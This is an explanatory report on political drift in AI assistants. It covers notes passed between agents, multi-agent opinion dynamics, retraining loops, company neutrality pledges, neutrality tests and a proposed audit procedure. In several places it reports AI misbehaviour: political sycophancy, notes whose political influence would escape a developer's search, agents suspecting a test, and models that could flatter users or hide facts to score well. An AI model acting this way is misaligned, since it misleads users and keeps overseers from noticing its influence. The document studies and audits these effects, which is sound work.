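In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance that would work in a different setting. New agents then did the easy version of the job with one of these notes in their context. Agents with notes from the repetitive condition gave more critical answers on average, although their own work had gone smoothly. The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described what the job had been like, so a developer who searched agents' notes for political content would probably miss them.

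The experiment makes this transfer easier than it would normally be. The instruction asked for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites reflections on being treated badly. Working notes usually record file locations and methods. Some agents' writing also showed that they suspected a test. Repetitive work caused the original shift, so whether notes would carry the effect of a partisan document just as well is still untested. They might carry it better, since a summary of a manifesto contains the manifesto's arguments.

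### Groups of agents

Messages between agents can also preserve a position after the original text is gone. If one agent reads a partisan report and argues for the report's position to a second agent, the second can repeat the argument without having seen the report.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of groups of 32 agents, each agent playing a person with a given background and politics. In every round, an agent voted five times on whether its character would agree with a political statement, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". It then sent its position and one reason to the agents it was connected to. The agents kept no record of earlier rounds and had only their character, the statement and the latest messages, so any lasting change in a group's opinion had to pass from one round to the next through those messages.

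The researchers measured political direction with 12 statements, six that a right-leaning person would agree with and six that a left-leaning person would. This balance prevents a general habit of agreeing from looking like a political shift. The table shows the share of groups whose average opinion leaned right, and how many groups changed sides over eight rounds.

| Model | Leaned right at start | Leaned right after 8 rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
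|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

Three of the four models moved right, although nobody had given the agents partisan material. El and colleagues suggest that discussion can amplify biases the agents inherit from the underlying model. That fits Gemma, which leaned right from the start, but GPT-4o-mini began well to the left and still moved right.

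The rightward shift is weak evidence about groups of current assistants speaking for themselves. It can't be attributed to argument without a control, because agents first answered with no messages in their context and answered every later time with some. Even unrelated text can shift answers, as the pasta and chess articles did in the experiment with the Dallas briefings, and El and colleagues report no test with neutral messages. Each model's 480 groups also discussed only 12 statements between them, so a few statements could account for much of the movement. The researchers had chosen statements on which the agents' answers varied most, and the four models are small or old.

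### Two models of how opinions change

Researchers have long used simple equations to describe how people in a group influence one another. In the DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, including their own. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, repeated averaging normally leads to agreement. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person also keeps giving some weight to the opinion they started with, so disagreement can last indefinitely.

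A version with one assistant and one constant source shows why the anchor matters:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a*[(1 − *w*)*x*(*t*) + *wm*] + (1 − *a*)*x*(0)

Here *x*(*t*) is the assistant's position after *t* rounds, *x*(0) is its starting position, *m* is the source's position and *w* is the weight the assistant gives the source in each round. The number *a* runs from 0 to 1, and a higher *a* means a weaker anchor. At *a* = 1 there is no anchor, as in the DeGroot model.

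In this example, the assistant starts at 0, the source is at 1, and *w* is 0.2. The position settles when *x*(*t* + 1) equals *x*(*t*), which gives *x* = *aw* / [1 − *a*(1 − *w*)]. The last column of the table shows what happens if the source is then removed, so that *w* becomes 0.

| *a* | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Resting point | 10 rounds after the source stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
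| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from fitting the equation to any assistant. The first-round shifts at *a* = 0.9 and *a* = 1 are almost the same, so the shift after one round may reveal little about the long run. In the equation, with any anchor, the shift lasts only as long as something keeps supplying the source's position. Opening a new chat without memory returns the assistant to *x*(0) at once, while a saved memory acts like a source that never stops.

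Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, tested which equations describe real language models. Ten agents with different characters discussed government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Each agent received every statement, had its own recent opinions in its context, and answered the same six survey questions after each round. The researchers combined each agent's answers into a position from -1 to +1 and measured the group's spread as a standard deviation, which began at 0.47. They also ran groups without discussion.

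| Model | Final spread with discussion | Compared with no discussion | Best-fitting equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | +0.09 | Push towards the two extremes |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | -0.26 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | -0.14 | Pull towards one common point |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | +0.02 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | -0.16 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | -0.08 | No clear winner |

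The plain DeGroot equation was not clearly the best fit for any of the six AI models. The evidence for the Friedkin–Johnsen equation was strong for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but only moderate for GPT-4.1. On another topic, the four-day working week, Friedkin–Johnsen also became the best fit for both Claude Sonnet models, while the best fit for Gemini changed to the equation with a push towards the extremes. The best-fitting equation for a model can therefore depend on the topic.

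A good fit doesn't show that the agents influenced one another, either. Claude Opus 5's agents ended up close together after discussion, but they came just as close when they only answered the survey repeatedly. GPT-4.1's agents moved further apart without discussion, to a spread of 0.60, so discussion had a large effect on them even though their spread after discussion was still wide.

Social influence is clearer in a second set-up, where five agents played characters strongly committed to subsidies and five played characters strongly opposed. Without discussion, all the agents of the five models tested stayed on their assigned side for 20 rounds. With discussion, all of GPT-4.1's and Gemini's agents still stayed on their side, but only 90 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 60 percent of Claude Opus 5's did. About half of the other Claude Opus 5 agents crossed to the opposite side, and the rest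 apparently ended exactly in the middle. In this experiment, some recent models gave up an assigned position more readily than the older GPT-4.1.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues designed the study to test simulations of society. An agent giving up an assigned character is different from an assistant changing its default answers. The study is more directly relevant to developers who give several agents opposing roles so that they check one another. If the agents converge from reading each other's messages, the final answer will contain less disagreement than the developer intended.

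### Retraining

In the equation, notes and memories change *x*(*t*), but retraining changes the starting point *x*(0). Every user of the new version gets the changed position, and clearing the context doesn't remove it.

There is good evidence that political text can shift a model's positions when a developer includes it in the training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. A difference between languages could have several causes, so these comparisons alone don't identify state media as the source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites more direct evidence from training experiments, in which further pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more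 favourable to the Chinese government.

The audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later checked newer models and found that they could complete phrases from state-coordinated media much more often than the older ones. The newer models have memorized more of this text, but that need not make their answers more favourable. The state media also existed independently of the assistants. Drift would reinforce itself only if a model learned from text that earlier assistants had slanted.

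In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on human social media posts, had it write new ones, mixed these with more human posts and trained a fresh model on the mixture, repeating the loop for 20 generations. Political lean grew, shrank or reversed, depending on the lean of the human posts. The models had only one to two billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that such a loop always pushes a model further in the direction it already leans.

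Results for other traits are similarly mixed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a gender gap in how well models predicted people's occupations generally widened over rounds of training on AI-written text, but stayed roughly the same when the text was human-written. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and trained each new model on text written by the previous one. The trait usually stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials, and the text usually became less coherent as the trait grew.

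Training on preferences gave different results. Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers to the original model's, and trained on those preferences in repeated cycles. The traits often kept growing, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the original model. None of the four traits tested this way was political, and real users don't always prefer the newest model's answers.

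Repeatedly retraining the same model on user ratings is nevertheless the most plausible way for political sycophancy to become permanent. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, each version could agree a little more than the last. If its users are on both the left and the right, the model could learn to move further towards whichever user it is talking to without its average position changing much.

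## What political neutrality an assistant can realistically promise

Developers control an assistant's training and standing instructions, but not what it reads once people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless published commitments on how their assistants should handle politics, and the US government requires neutrality in the language models it buys. Most of these commitments describe how an assistant should answer a political question, but not whether it should answer the same way after reading a manifesto.

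### What companies and the US government have committed to

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the sentence "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." The detailed rules are in the company's Model Spec. The blogger thezvi lists the rules from the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They include assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and not helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

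Users can override some of these rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. A partisan report uploaded for a summary is not an instruction from any of them, so on a natural reading the model should stay objective after processing it. The Model Spec does not guarantee this, however. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" that OpenAI keeps trying to bring its systems closer to.

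Anthropic calls its aim even-handedness. According to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms where possible, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The company puts these rules in the system prompt of its own app. It also trains Claude to have traits such as answering in a way that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative. According to a footnote, customers who build their own products on Claude are exempt and may configure it to reflect their own values.

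In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that guides Claude's training, Anthropic says that, as a rule of thumb, an attempt to influence someone is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it or would expect the person to be upset on finding out. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match these ideals, and promises to report the gaps.

xAI makes Grok's system prompt public, which lets outsiders read the company's instructions but doesn't commit it to neutrality. Moa Johansson, a computer scientist quoted in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), points out that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. A published prompt may also leave out something important. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on separate code that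 ran before the model.

The American executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, from July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts. Because the order concerns what developers do on purpose, it seems not to cover an unintended shift caused by a document in the context.

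These commitments also serve the companies' interests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its post as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Earlier, in January 2025, OpenAI removed the words "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, which a spokesperson said was to streamline the document (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, 2025).

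### What the companies' own tests cover

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In a neutral question about the US border, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user claims that the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without a valid reason.

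The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even the company's own reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, did not score zero.

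OpenAI also applied the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, however. If 2 percent were political, for example, up to 0.5 percent of those political responses could show signs of bias.

Anthropic's test compares answers to mirrored requests, such as a request to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and a matching one for a Republican policy. It has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Its judgments agreed with GPT-5's on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders agreed with one another on 85 percent in a similar exercise. The comparison between companies is less reliable because Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt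 that asks for even-handedness but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so their scores may not match those of the products people use.

Anthropic says that its test covers only "single-turn" interactions, in which the model gives one response to one short prompt. OpenAI also graded one response to each question, and it left out web search because retrieval involves separate systems. Neither test puts a book, a set of search results or a saved memory into the context, so a good score is not evidence that an assistant stays neutral after reading such material. The charged questions do show how models respond to a user's loaded wording within a single message. The sample of real traffic may include conversations with uploaded documents, but it can't reveal drift without the answers ChatGPT would have given before reading them.

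### How assistants do before they have read anything

Two outside tests in 2026 seem to disagree about whether assistants start out neutral. In June the Washington Post put political questions to six models and found that most of them leaned left. In October a team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that almost 150,000 texts on Swedish politics did not favour any party. The table shows both results alongside the scores from Anthropic's test. The Washington Post figures come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and the Swedish figures come from *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026).

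| Developer | Even-handed on mirrored requests (Anthropic's test) | Only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post) | Mostly neutral text (Swedish study, out of 107 propositions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
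| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) |

OpenAI's model was the most slanted in the American test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. The two tests used different OpenAI models, which could explain part of the difference, but both tests used the same versions of Grok and DeepSeek.

The Washington Post counted answers that gave arguments for only one side. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare, and gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as a conservative chatbot, gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers. Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including an exclusively right-leaning one on trans rights, but still leaned left more often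 than right. The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

Bruinsma and colleagues gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or a social media post, on each of 107 propositions from Swedish election campaigns. They phrased each task neutrally, positively and negatively, which made 24,717 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text from +2 (wholly for the proposition) to -2 (wholly against it). The researchers compared each model's average position on 97 of the propositions with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to every model, but no difference in distance between parties remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

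That result is weaker evidence of neutrality than it sounds. The parties' positions were always -2, -1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote only balanced text would score 0 everywhere and be between one and two points away from every party. A party that often chose "agree" over "completely agree" would look closer to the model, whatever its politics. The distances in the study all lie between 1.45 and 1.92, within the range such a model would produce.

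The models also tended to support whichever proposition they were given. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any of the 107 neutrally phrased propositions. The five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on average) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although Bruinsma and colleagues describe these propositions as pointing in opposite directions. The "neutral" phrasing probably contributed, since their own example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. If a model argues for both left-wing and right-wing propositions because of how the task is worded, its average position will be near the middle even if it would take a side when asked directly.

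Grok's lean is harder to attribute to wording, because it moved in a conservative direction on propositions with opposite wording. It opposed a third legal gender (-0.46) and strongly supported repealing the Act (+1.92). On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other models averaged -0.03. The researchers have not finished checking the classifier against human coders, so the exact scores are provisional.

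How neutral an assistant appears also depends on the country. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, an earlier American study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that a moderate text may sit to the left in the United States but near the centre in Sweden, which has higher taxes and more generous welfare. Chatbots can still favour some parties in a multiparty system. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports a Danish study in which all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. That question calls for a choice, so it leaves less room to present both sides than a request for a policy brief does.

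On this evidence, no company can truthfully promise an assistant without political bias "in any direction", even before the assistant has read anything. The starting lean also complicates any promise about drift. If an assistant that leans left reads a conservative essay and moves towards the centre, a test of its position alone would show an improvement, even though a single document had shifted its answers. A developer therefore needs to make separate commitments about where an assistant stands and how far reading can move it.

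### What neutrality could mean

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no assistant can be fully neutral. As Bruinsma and colleagues summarize the argument, neutrality has several meanings that can conflict, and removing all political judgment is neither feasible nor always desirable. For example, if a user asks about fraud in an election whose result courts have confirmed, giving both sides equal space would misrepresent the evidence, following the evidence would favour one side, and refusing to answer would help whoever benefits from the doubt.

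Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and propose ways to do so at different levels. An assistant can decline a question, present a range of reasonable views, or tell the user that an answer is slanted. A developer can apply the same rules to every political group and disclose how the system works. The market can offer a choice of assistants with different leanings. Such a choice offers little protection against drift, since all five models in the retrieval experiment moved towards the political leaning of the added passages.

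The simplest standard of neutrality is that an assistant should express no political opinion, and Anthropic's rule against unsolicited opinions comes close to it. An assistant that meets this standard can still pass on the slant of what it has read. If four of the five passages it retrieves argue for a rent cap, it can list their arguments accurately, without giving its own opinion, and still produce an answer that favors the cap.

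A stricter version would require that the assistant not affect what users believe. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains the problem with this requirement. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden after talking to language models. The models were told to include their own "subjective thoughts", but were not told to persuade anyone.

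A developer could train that effect away by repeating the experiment many times and rewarding versions of the model that left voting intentions unchanged. But this training would not distinguish good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones, so the model would learn to stop users from changing their minds, for instance by hiding relevant facts or arguing against sound points. Robotics researchers know the same problem, because a robot penalized for any change in its surroundings has an incentive to prevent changes that people make. Stray therefore does not treat the shift towards Biden as proof of bias, because whether it shows bias depends on how it came about.

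Equal treatment of mirrored requests, which Anthropic measures, avoids this problem because it doesn't require a judgment about what users should end up believing. Testing for it could also reveal some drift. If an assistant has read a long conservative book and then writes a richer essay for the conservative side than for the progressive one, a pair of mirrored requests would show the difference.

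An assistant that agrees with everybody would pass a test of even-handedness, because it could write an equally enthusiastic and one-sided essay for each user, which is political sycophancy. In Anthropic's results, Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 34 percent of its responses, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent but did so in 46 percent. OpenAI's test handles this better because it counts amplifying the user's slant as a fault. Graders can also mistake politeness for equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

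Stray's own proposal, which he calls maximum equal approval, makes the people on each side of a debate the judges. For a controversial question, the best answer is one that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Let *L*(*y*) be the share of people on the left who approve of answer *y* in this sense, and *R*(*y*) the share on the right. The highest approval that both sides reach is

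min[*L*(*y*), *R*(*y*)]

and the assistant should give the answer for which this number is largest. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's policy of a neutral point of view, turned into something that a survey can measure. The requirement of equal percentages can conflict with this rule if a developer applies it strictly. An answer with 70 percent approval on the left and 66 percent on the right scores 66, so it beats one with 65 percent on both sides. Strict equality would rule it out, although both sides like it better.

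This standard works well for detecting the effects of one-sided reading. Suppose 70 percent of people on the left and 68 percent on the right approve of an assistant's answer about rent control. After the assistant reads a landlords' report, 40 percent on the left and 80 percent on the right approve of its new answer. The lower of the two approval figures has fallen from 68 to 40 percent. It would fall even if every sentence in the new answer were true, because people on the left would notice what was missing.

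The main difficulty is cost, since nobody can survey both sides about every answer an assistant gives. A developer could survey people about a sample of answers and train a model to predict their approval, but that model would have its own errors and slant. Someone must also decide which sides count, which is harder in Sweden, with eight parties in parliament, than in a debate between two sides. People can also withhold approval from an accurate answer because they dislike the facts. Stray accepts that the method won't always give an ideal result, but defends it as a democratic default when nobody has more specific knowledge.

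The "truth-seeking" that the US order requires is based on fidelity to evidence. Unlike a promise of unchanging answers, this standard lets an assistant take account of a sound new study. But an assistant that is faithful only to the documents in its context will pass on their slant, as in the retrieval experiment. To resist that slant, it has to weigh the documents against everything else it could find, including arguments that none of them mention. Even then, evidence can show how a rent cap affects new building, but not how much that matters compared with protecting current tenants.

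### Deliberation as a standard for influence

Another option is to judge an assistant by how it changes people's minds. University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment with three versions of ChatGPT, one ordinary, one liberal and one conservative. Both Democrats and Republicans who talked to a biased version were more likely to lean in its direction than those who talked to the ordinary one. An assistant that has drifted after reading partisan material might affect its users in a similar way, though probably less than one deliberately made partisan.

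*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as the standard for judging an assistant's influence on opinions. People may never agree on which direction an assistant should move its users on tax policy, but they might still agree that balanced briefings and discussion with opponents are a fair way for opinions to change. If conversations with an assistant move people's opinions as deliberative polls do, that is some reason to regard its influence as legitimate. A large difference would call for investigation.

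To test this, the researchers used 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six concerned taxes, benefits, fossil fuels, alternative energy and voting rules. The other six topics came from a forum on how chatbots should behave. They left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with the model. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss the proposals, and the rest talked to the same models about travel. The travel conversations controlled for the effect of using a chatbot at all,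 which was especially important for the questions about chatbots. The discussions of the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and participants sent an average of 6.6 messages.

About 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. These gross shifts include the noise in people's ratings. The effects were modest compared with those of models that researchers have told to persuade people.

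The main result is that average support for each proposal tended to move in the same direction after the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This association was significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and it held within each political party. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant association among people who had talked about travel, and they attribute the association in the other conversations to the content of the discussions. That is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large, so its test was less able to detect an association.

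Conversations with models also differed from deliberation in that they showed no sign of bringing opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions on the political proposals fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by 0.11 after the conversations. The rise may not be due to the discussions, since the difference from the travel group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged after the conversations (+0.03).

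Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy could be the reason. In a deliberative poll, participants meet people who disagree with them, while a model may give each user the answers they want to hear. If so, a model could move average opinion in the same direction as a poll while leaving the two parties as far apart as before. The experiment did not test this explanation. It may also be that one private conversation, even with a frank model, can't bring the parties closer together the way a weekend in a mixed group does.

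The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants rated them differently. Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant influences them.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the polls. A model could learn to move people towards the polls' results by flattering them or leaving out facts, and it would score well without following the fair process that made the polls a standard. A model might also differ from the polls because it gives users better information than the participants received, so a mismatch is not always a fault. The researchers want large differences examined case by case, with particular suspicion of any that would benefit the model's developer. They also acknowledge that the experts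 who choose a poll's briefing material have perspectives of their own, and that both the polls and the experiment involved only Americans.

The experiment tested models without first giving them partisan material. Repeating it with a one-sided report in the models' context would show whether an assistant's drift affects its users' views, and whether those views then stop moving in line with the polls. Because this takes thousands of participants, a developer could do it occasionally but not after every update.

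### Promises that outsiders can check

A developer can't guarantee answers that every user will accept as neutral, but it can make narrower promises that outsiders can test. For example, it could name a set of political questions and a set of partisan texts, and promise that the assistant's average answer after reading one of the texts will stay within a stated distance of its answer after reading a neutral text of the same length. The limit should allow some movement on the text's own subject, because a sound argument may deserve some weight. It can be much stricter on unrelated subjects, where the text gives no reason for a change.

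A second promise of this kind is symmetry, meaning that matched texts of equal strength from the left and the right should move an assistant's answers by similar amounts. The assistant still needs a limit on how far its answers can move. In the retrieval experiment, Claude's answers moved about equally far in both directions, but whoever controlled the documents still largely controlled the answer. Symmetry is also hard to achieve for an assistant that starts out on one side, because its answers have more room to move towards the other.

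Developers can also promise to show users which documents, search results and memories were in the context when the assistant wrote an answer. This information should come from the product's records, because experiments by Blandfort and colleagues showed that an assistant's own explanation of what influenced it is not reliable. Disclosure lets a user notice, for example, that four of five sources came from the same side, but it doesn't prevent drift.

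The easiest promise to keep is that, in a new conversation with memory switched off, the assistant will give the same answers as before it read anything, apart from random variation. This is likely by default because conversations don't change the model's weights. The developer would still have to keep stored profiles and other personal information out of the new conversation, and announce changes to the model or system prompt that could alter the answers.

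Each of these promises needs a stated scope. Anthropic's commitments apply to its own platforms, and a campaign group that builds a chatbot on Claude can give it partisan instructions. The group's users could not rely on a limit that Anthropic measured in its own app. Nor could users rely on a limit measured before a product gained web search or a new memory system, because each adds material that the original test did not include.

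Other promises are too vague to check, or depend on facts that outsiders can't observe. Nobody can show that an assistant has no bias in any direction, since the result changes with the questions, the country and the definition of bias. The US order's ban on intentionally encoded judgments depends on what the developer intended. Anthropic's rule of thumb about manipulation depends on what Claude would be comfortable disclosing, which users can't observe. Such statements can still guide training, and a company can fairly publish them as aims, but it is misleading to present them as properties the product already has.

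## How to audit a deployed assistant for political drift

A developer that promises a limit on drift has to measure it, and outsiders need a way to check the result. None of the experiments described so far has every part such a test needs. The experiment with partisan books, for example, had no neutral book for comparison.

### The procedure

A full audit takes seven steps.

1. Write a set of contested policy questions. Agreement should be the left-leaning answer on half of them and the right-leaning answer on the other half, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. Include some questions on the subject of the texts and some on unrelated subjects, where the texts give no reason for a change.
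2. Prepare texts of equal length: one that argues for the left, one that argues for the right, one that gives both sides, and a control text on something like gardening. Ask readers from both parties to rate the strength of the partisan texts. Use several texts of each kind, since a single essay may be unusually persuasive.
3. Ask each question several times with nothing else in the context, in a new conversation each time and with memory off. The average answer is the baseline, and the differences between repeats show the noise floor.
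4. In a new conversation, give the assistant one text with an ordinary task, such as summarizing it, and then ask one question. Do this for every combination of text and question, as many times as in step 3.
5. Put the questions in three forms: a forced choice, a request for a written answer, and a task in which the assistant has to act, such as picking three sources from a fixed list.
6. After the assistant has read a text, ask again in a new conversation with memory off, where the answers should return to the baseline. Then ask in a new conversation with memory on. A difference between the two shows what memory carried over.
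7. Repeat the test for each release, and whenever the product gains a feature that adds material to the context.

Steps 3 and 4 should run side by side, because a product can change during the test. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, through the apps ordinary users see. Each chatbot scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents from -5 to +5. Vasilyev found three changes to the services during that month that altered the judgments and left little or no trace in the interface.

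Claude Opus 5 scored 8 to 14 percent of the actions as having no material effect, depending on its effort setting, on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. On other days the figure was at most 2.5 percent. Vasilyev picked out those five days after seeing the data, which exaggerates the contrast, but comparing all the days before the release with all the days after it also showed a difference. An auditor who measured the baseline that week and tested the partisan texts a week later could have mistaken the change for drift. Running all the conditions in random order within each day prevents this mistake.

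Vasilyev's results also support asking one question per conversation. Answers from consecutive days differed more than answers from the same day, most likely because Vasilyev reshuffled the list of actions every night. If an auditor puts 50 questions in one message, the order of the questions also adds noise.

### Three measures and an invented example

For this audit, the stance score has to show left and right. The auditor therefore codes an answer as +1 if it takes the right-leaning position, 0 if it is neutral and -1 if it takes the left-leaning position, whether or not that means agreeing with the question. Three measures follow from the average scores:

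Shift = score after reading − score before reading

Net drift = shift after the text − shift after the control text

Asymmetry = the difference in size between the net drifts after the left and right texts

Unlike the net shift that some studies report, net drift subtracts the shift measured with a control text. The figures below are invented.

| Text | Score | Shift | Net drift |
|---|---|---|---|
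| None (baseline) | -0.10 | | |
| Control | -0.08 | +0.02 | |
| Left | -0.30 | -0.20 | -0.22 |
| Right | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Balanced | -0.05 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

This assistant starts slightly left of centre and moves towards whichever side it reads. A net drift of -0.22 means, for example, that 22 answers in 100 moved one step to the left, from right to neutral or from neutral to left. The rightward drift is 0.30 and the leftward drift is 0.22, so the asymmetry is 0.08. Without the control text, it would have looked like 0.12, so a third of the apparent asymmetry came from reading any text, partisan or not.

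The starting lean could explain much of the rest. From -0.10, the score can fall by 0.90 or rise by 1.10. If the assistant drifted by the same fraction of the available room in each direction, a leftward drift of 0.22 would correspond to a rightward drift of about 0.27, leaving only 0.03 to explain.

Net drift is the score after the partisan text minus the score after the control text (-0.30 + 0.08 = -0.22), so the baseline cancels out. The auditor still needs the baseline to see where the assistant stands and whether it returns there after a reset. If resources are short, it is better to use them for the control text, because an error in the control score affects every net drift in the table.

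### How many questions an audit needs

The auditor compares the answers to each question after the partisan text with the answers to the same question after the control text. Each question gives one pair. The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the drift, *d*, measured in standard deviations of the differences within pairs:

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) / *d*]²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of reporting drift when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting real drift. For a drift of 0.1 standard deviations, *n* = 28² = 784 pairs. A drift of 0.2 needs 196 pairs, and 0.5 needs about 31.

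If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the stance scale, the leftward drift of 0.22 in the example is 0.37 standard deviations, and about 60 questions would be enough to detect it. An audit with 60 questions that found no drift would still have a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. A report of "no drift" should state that margin, since a real drift of 0.1 could easily lie within it.

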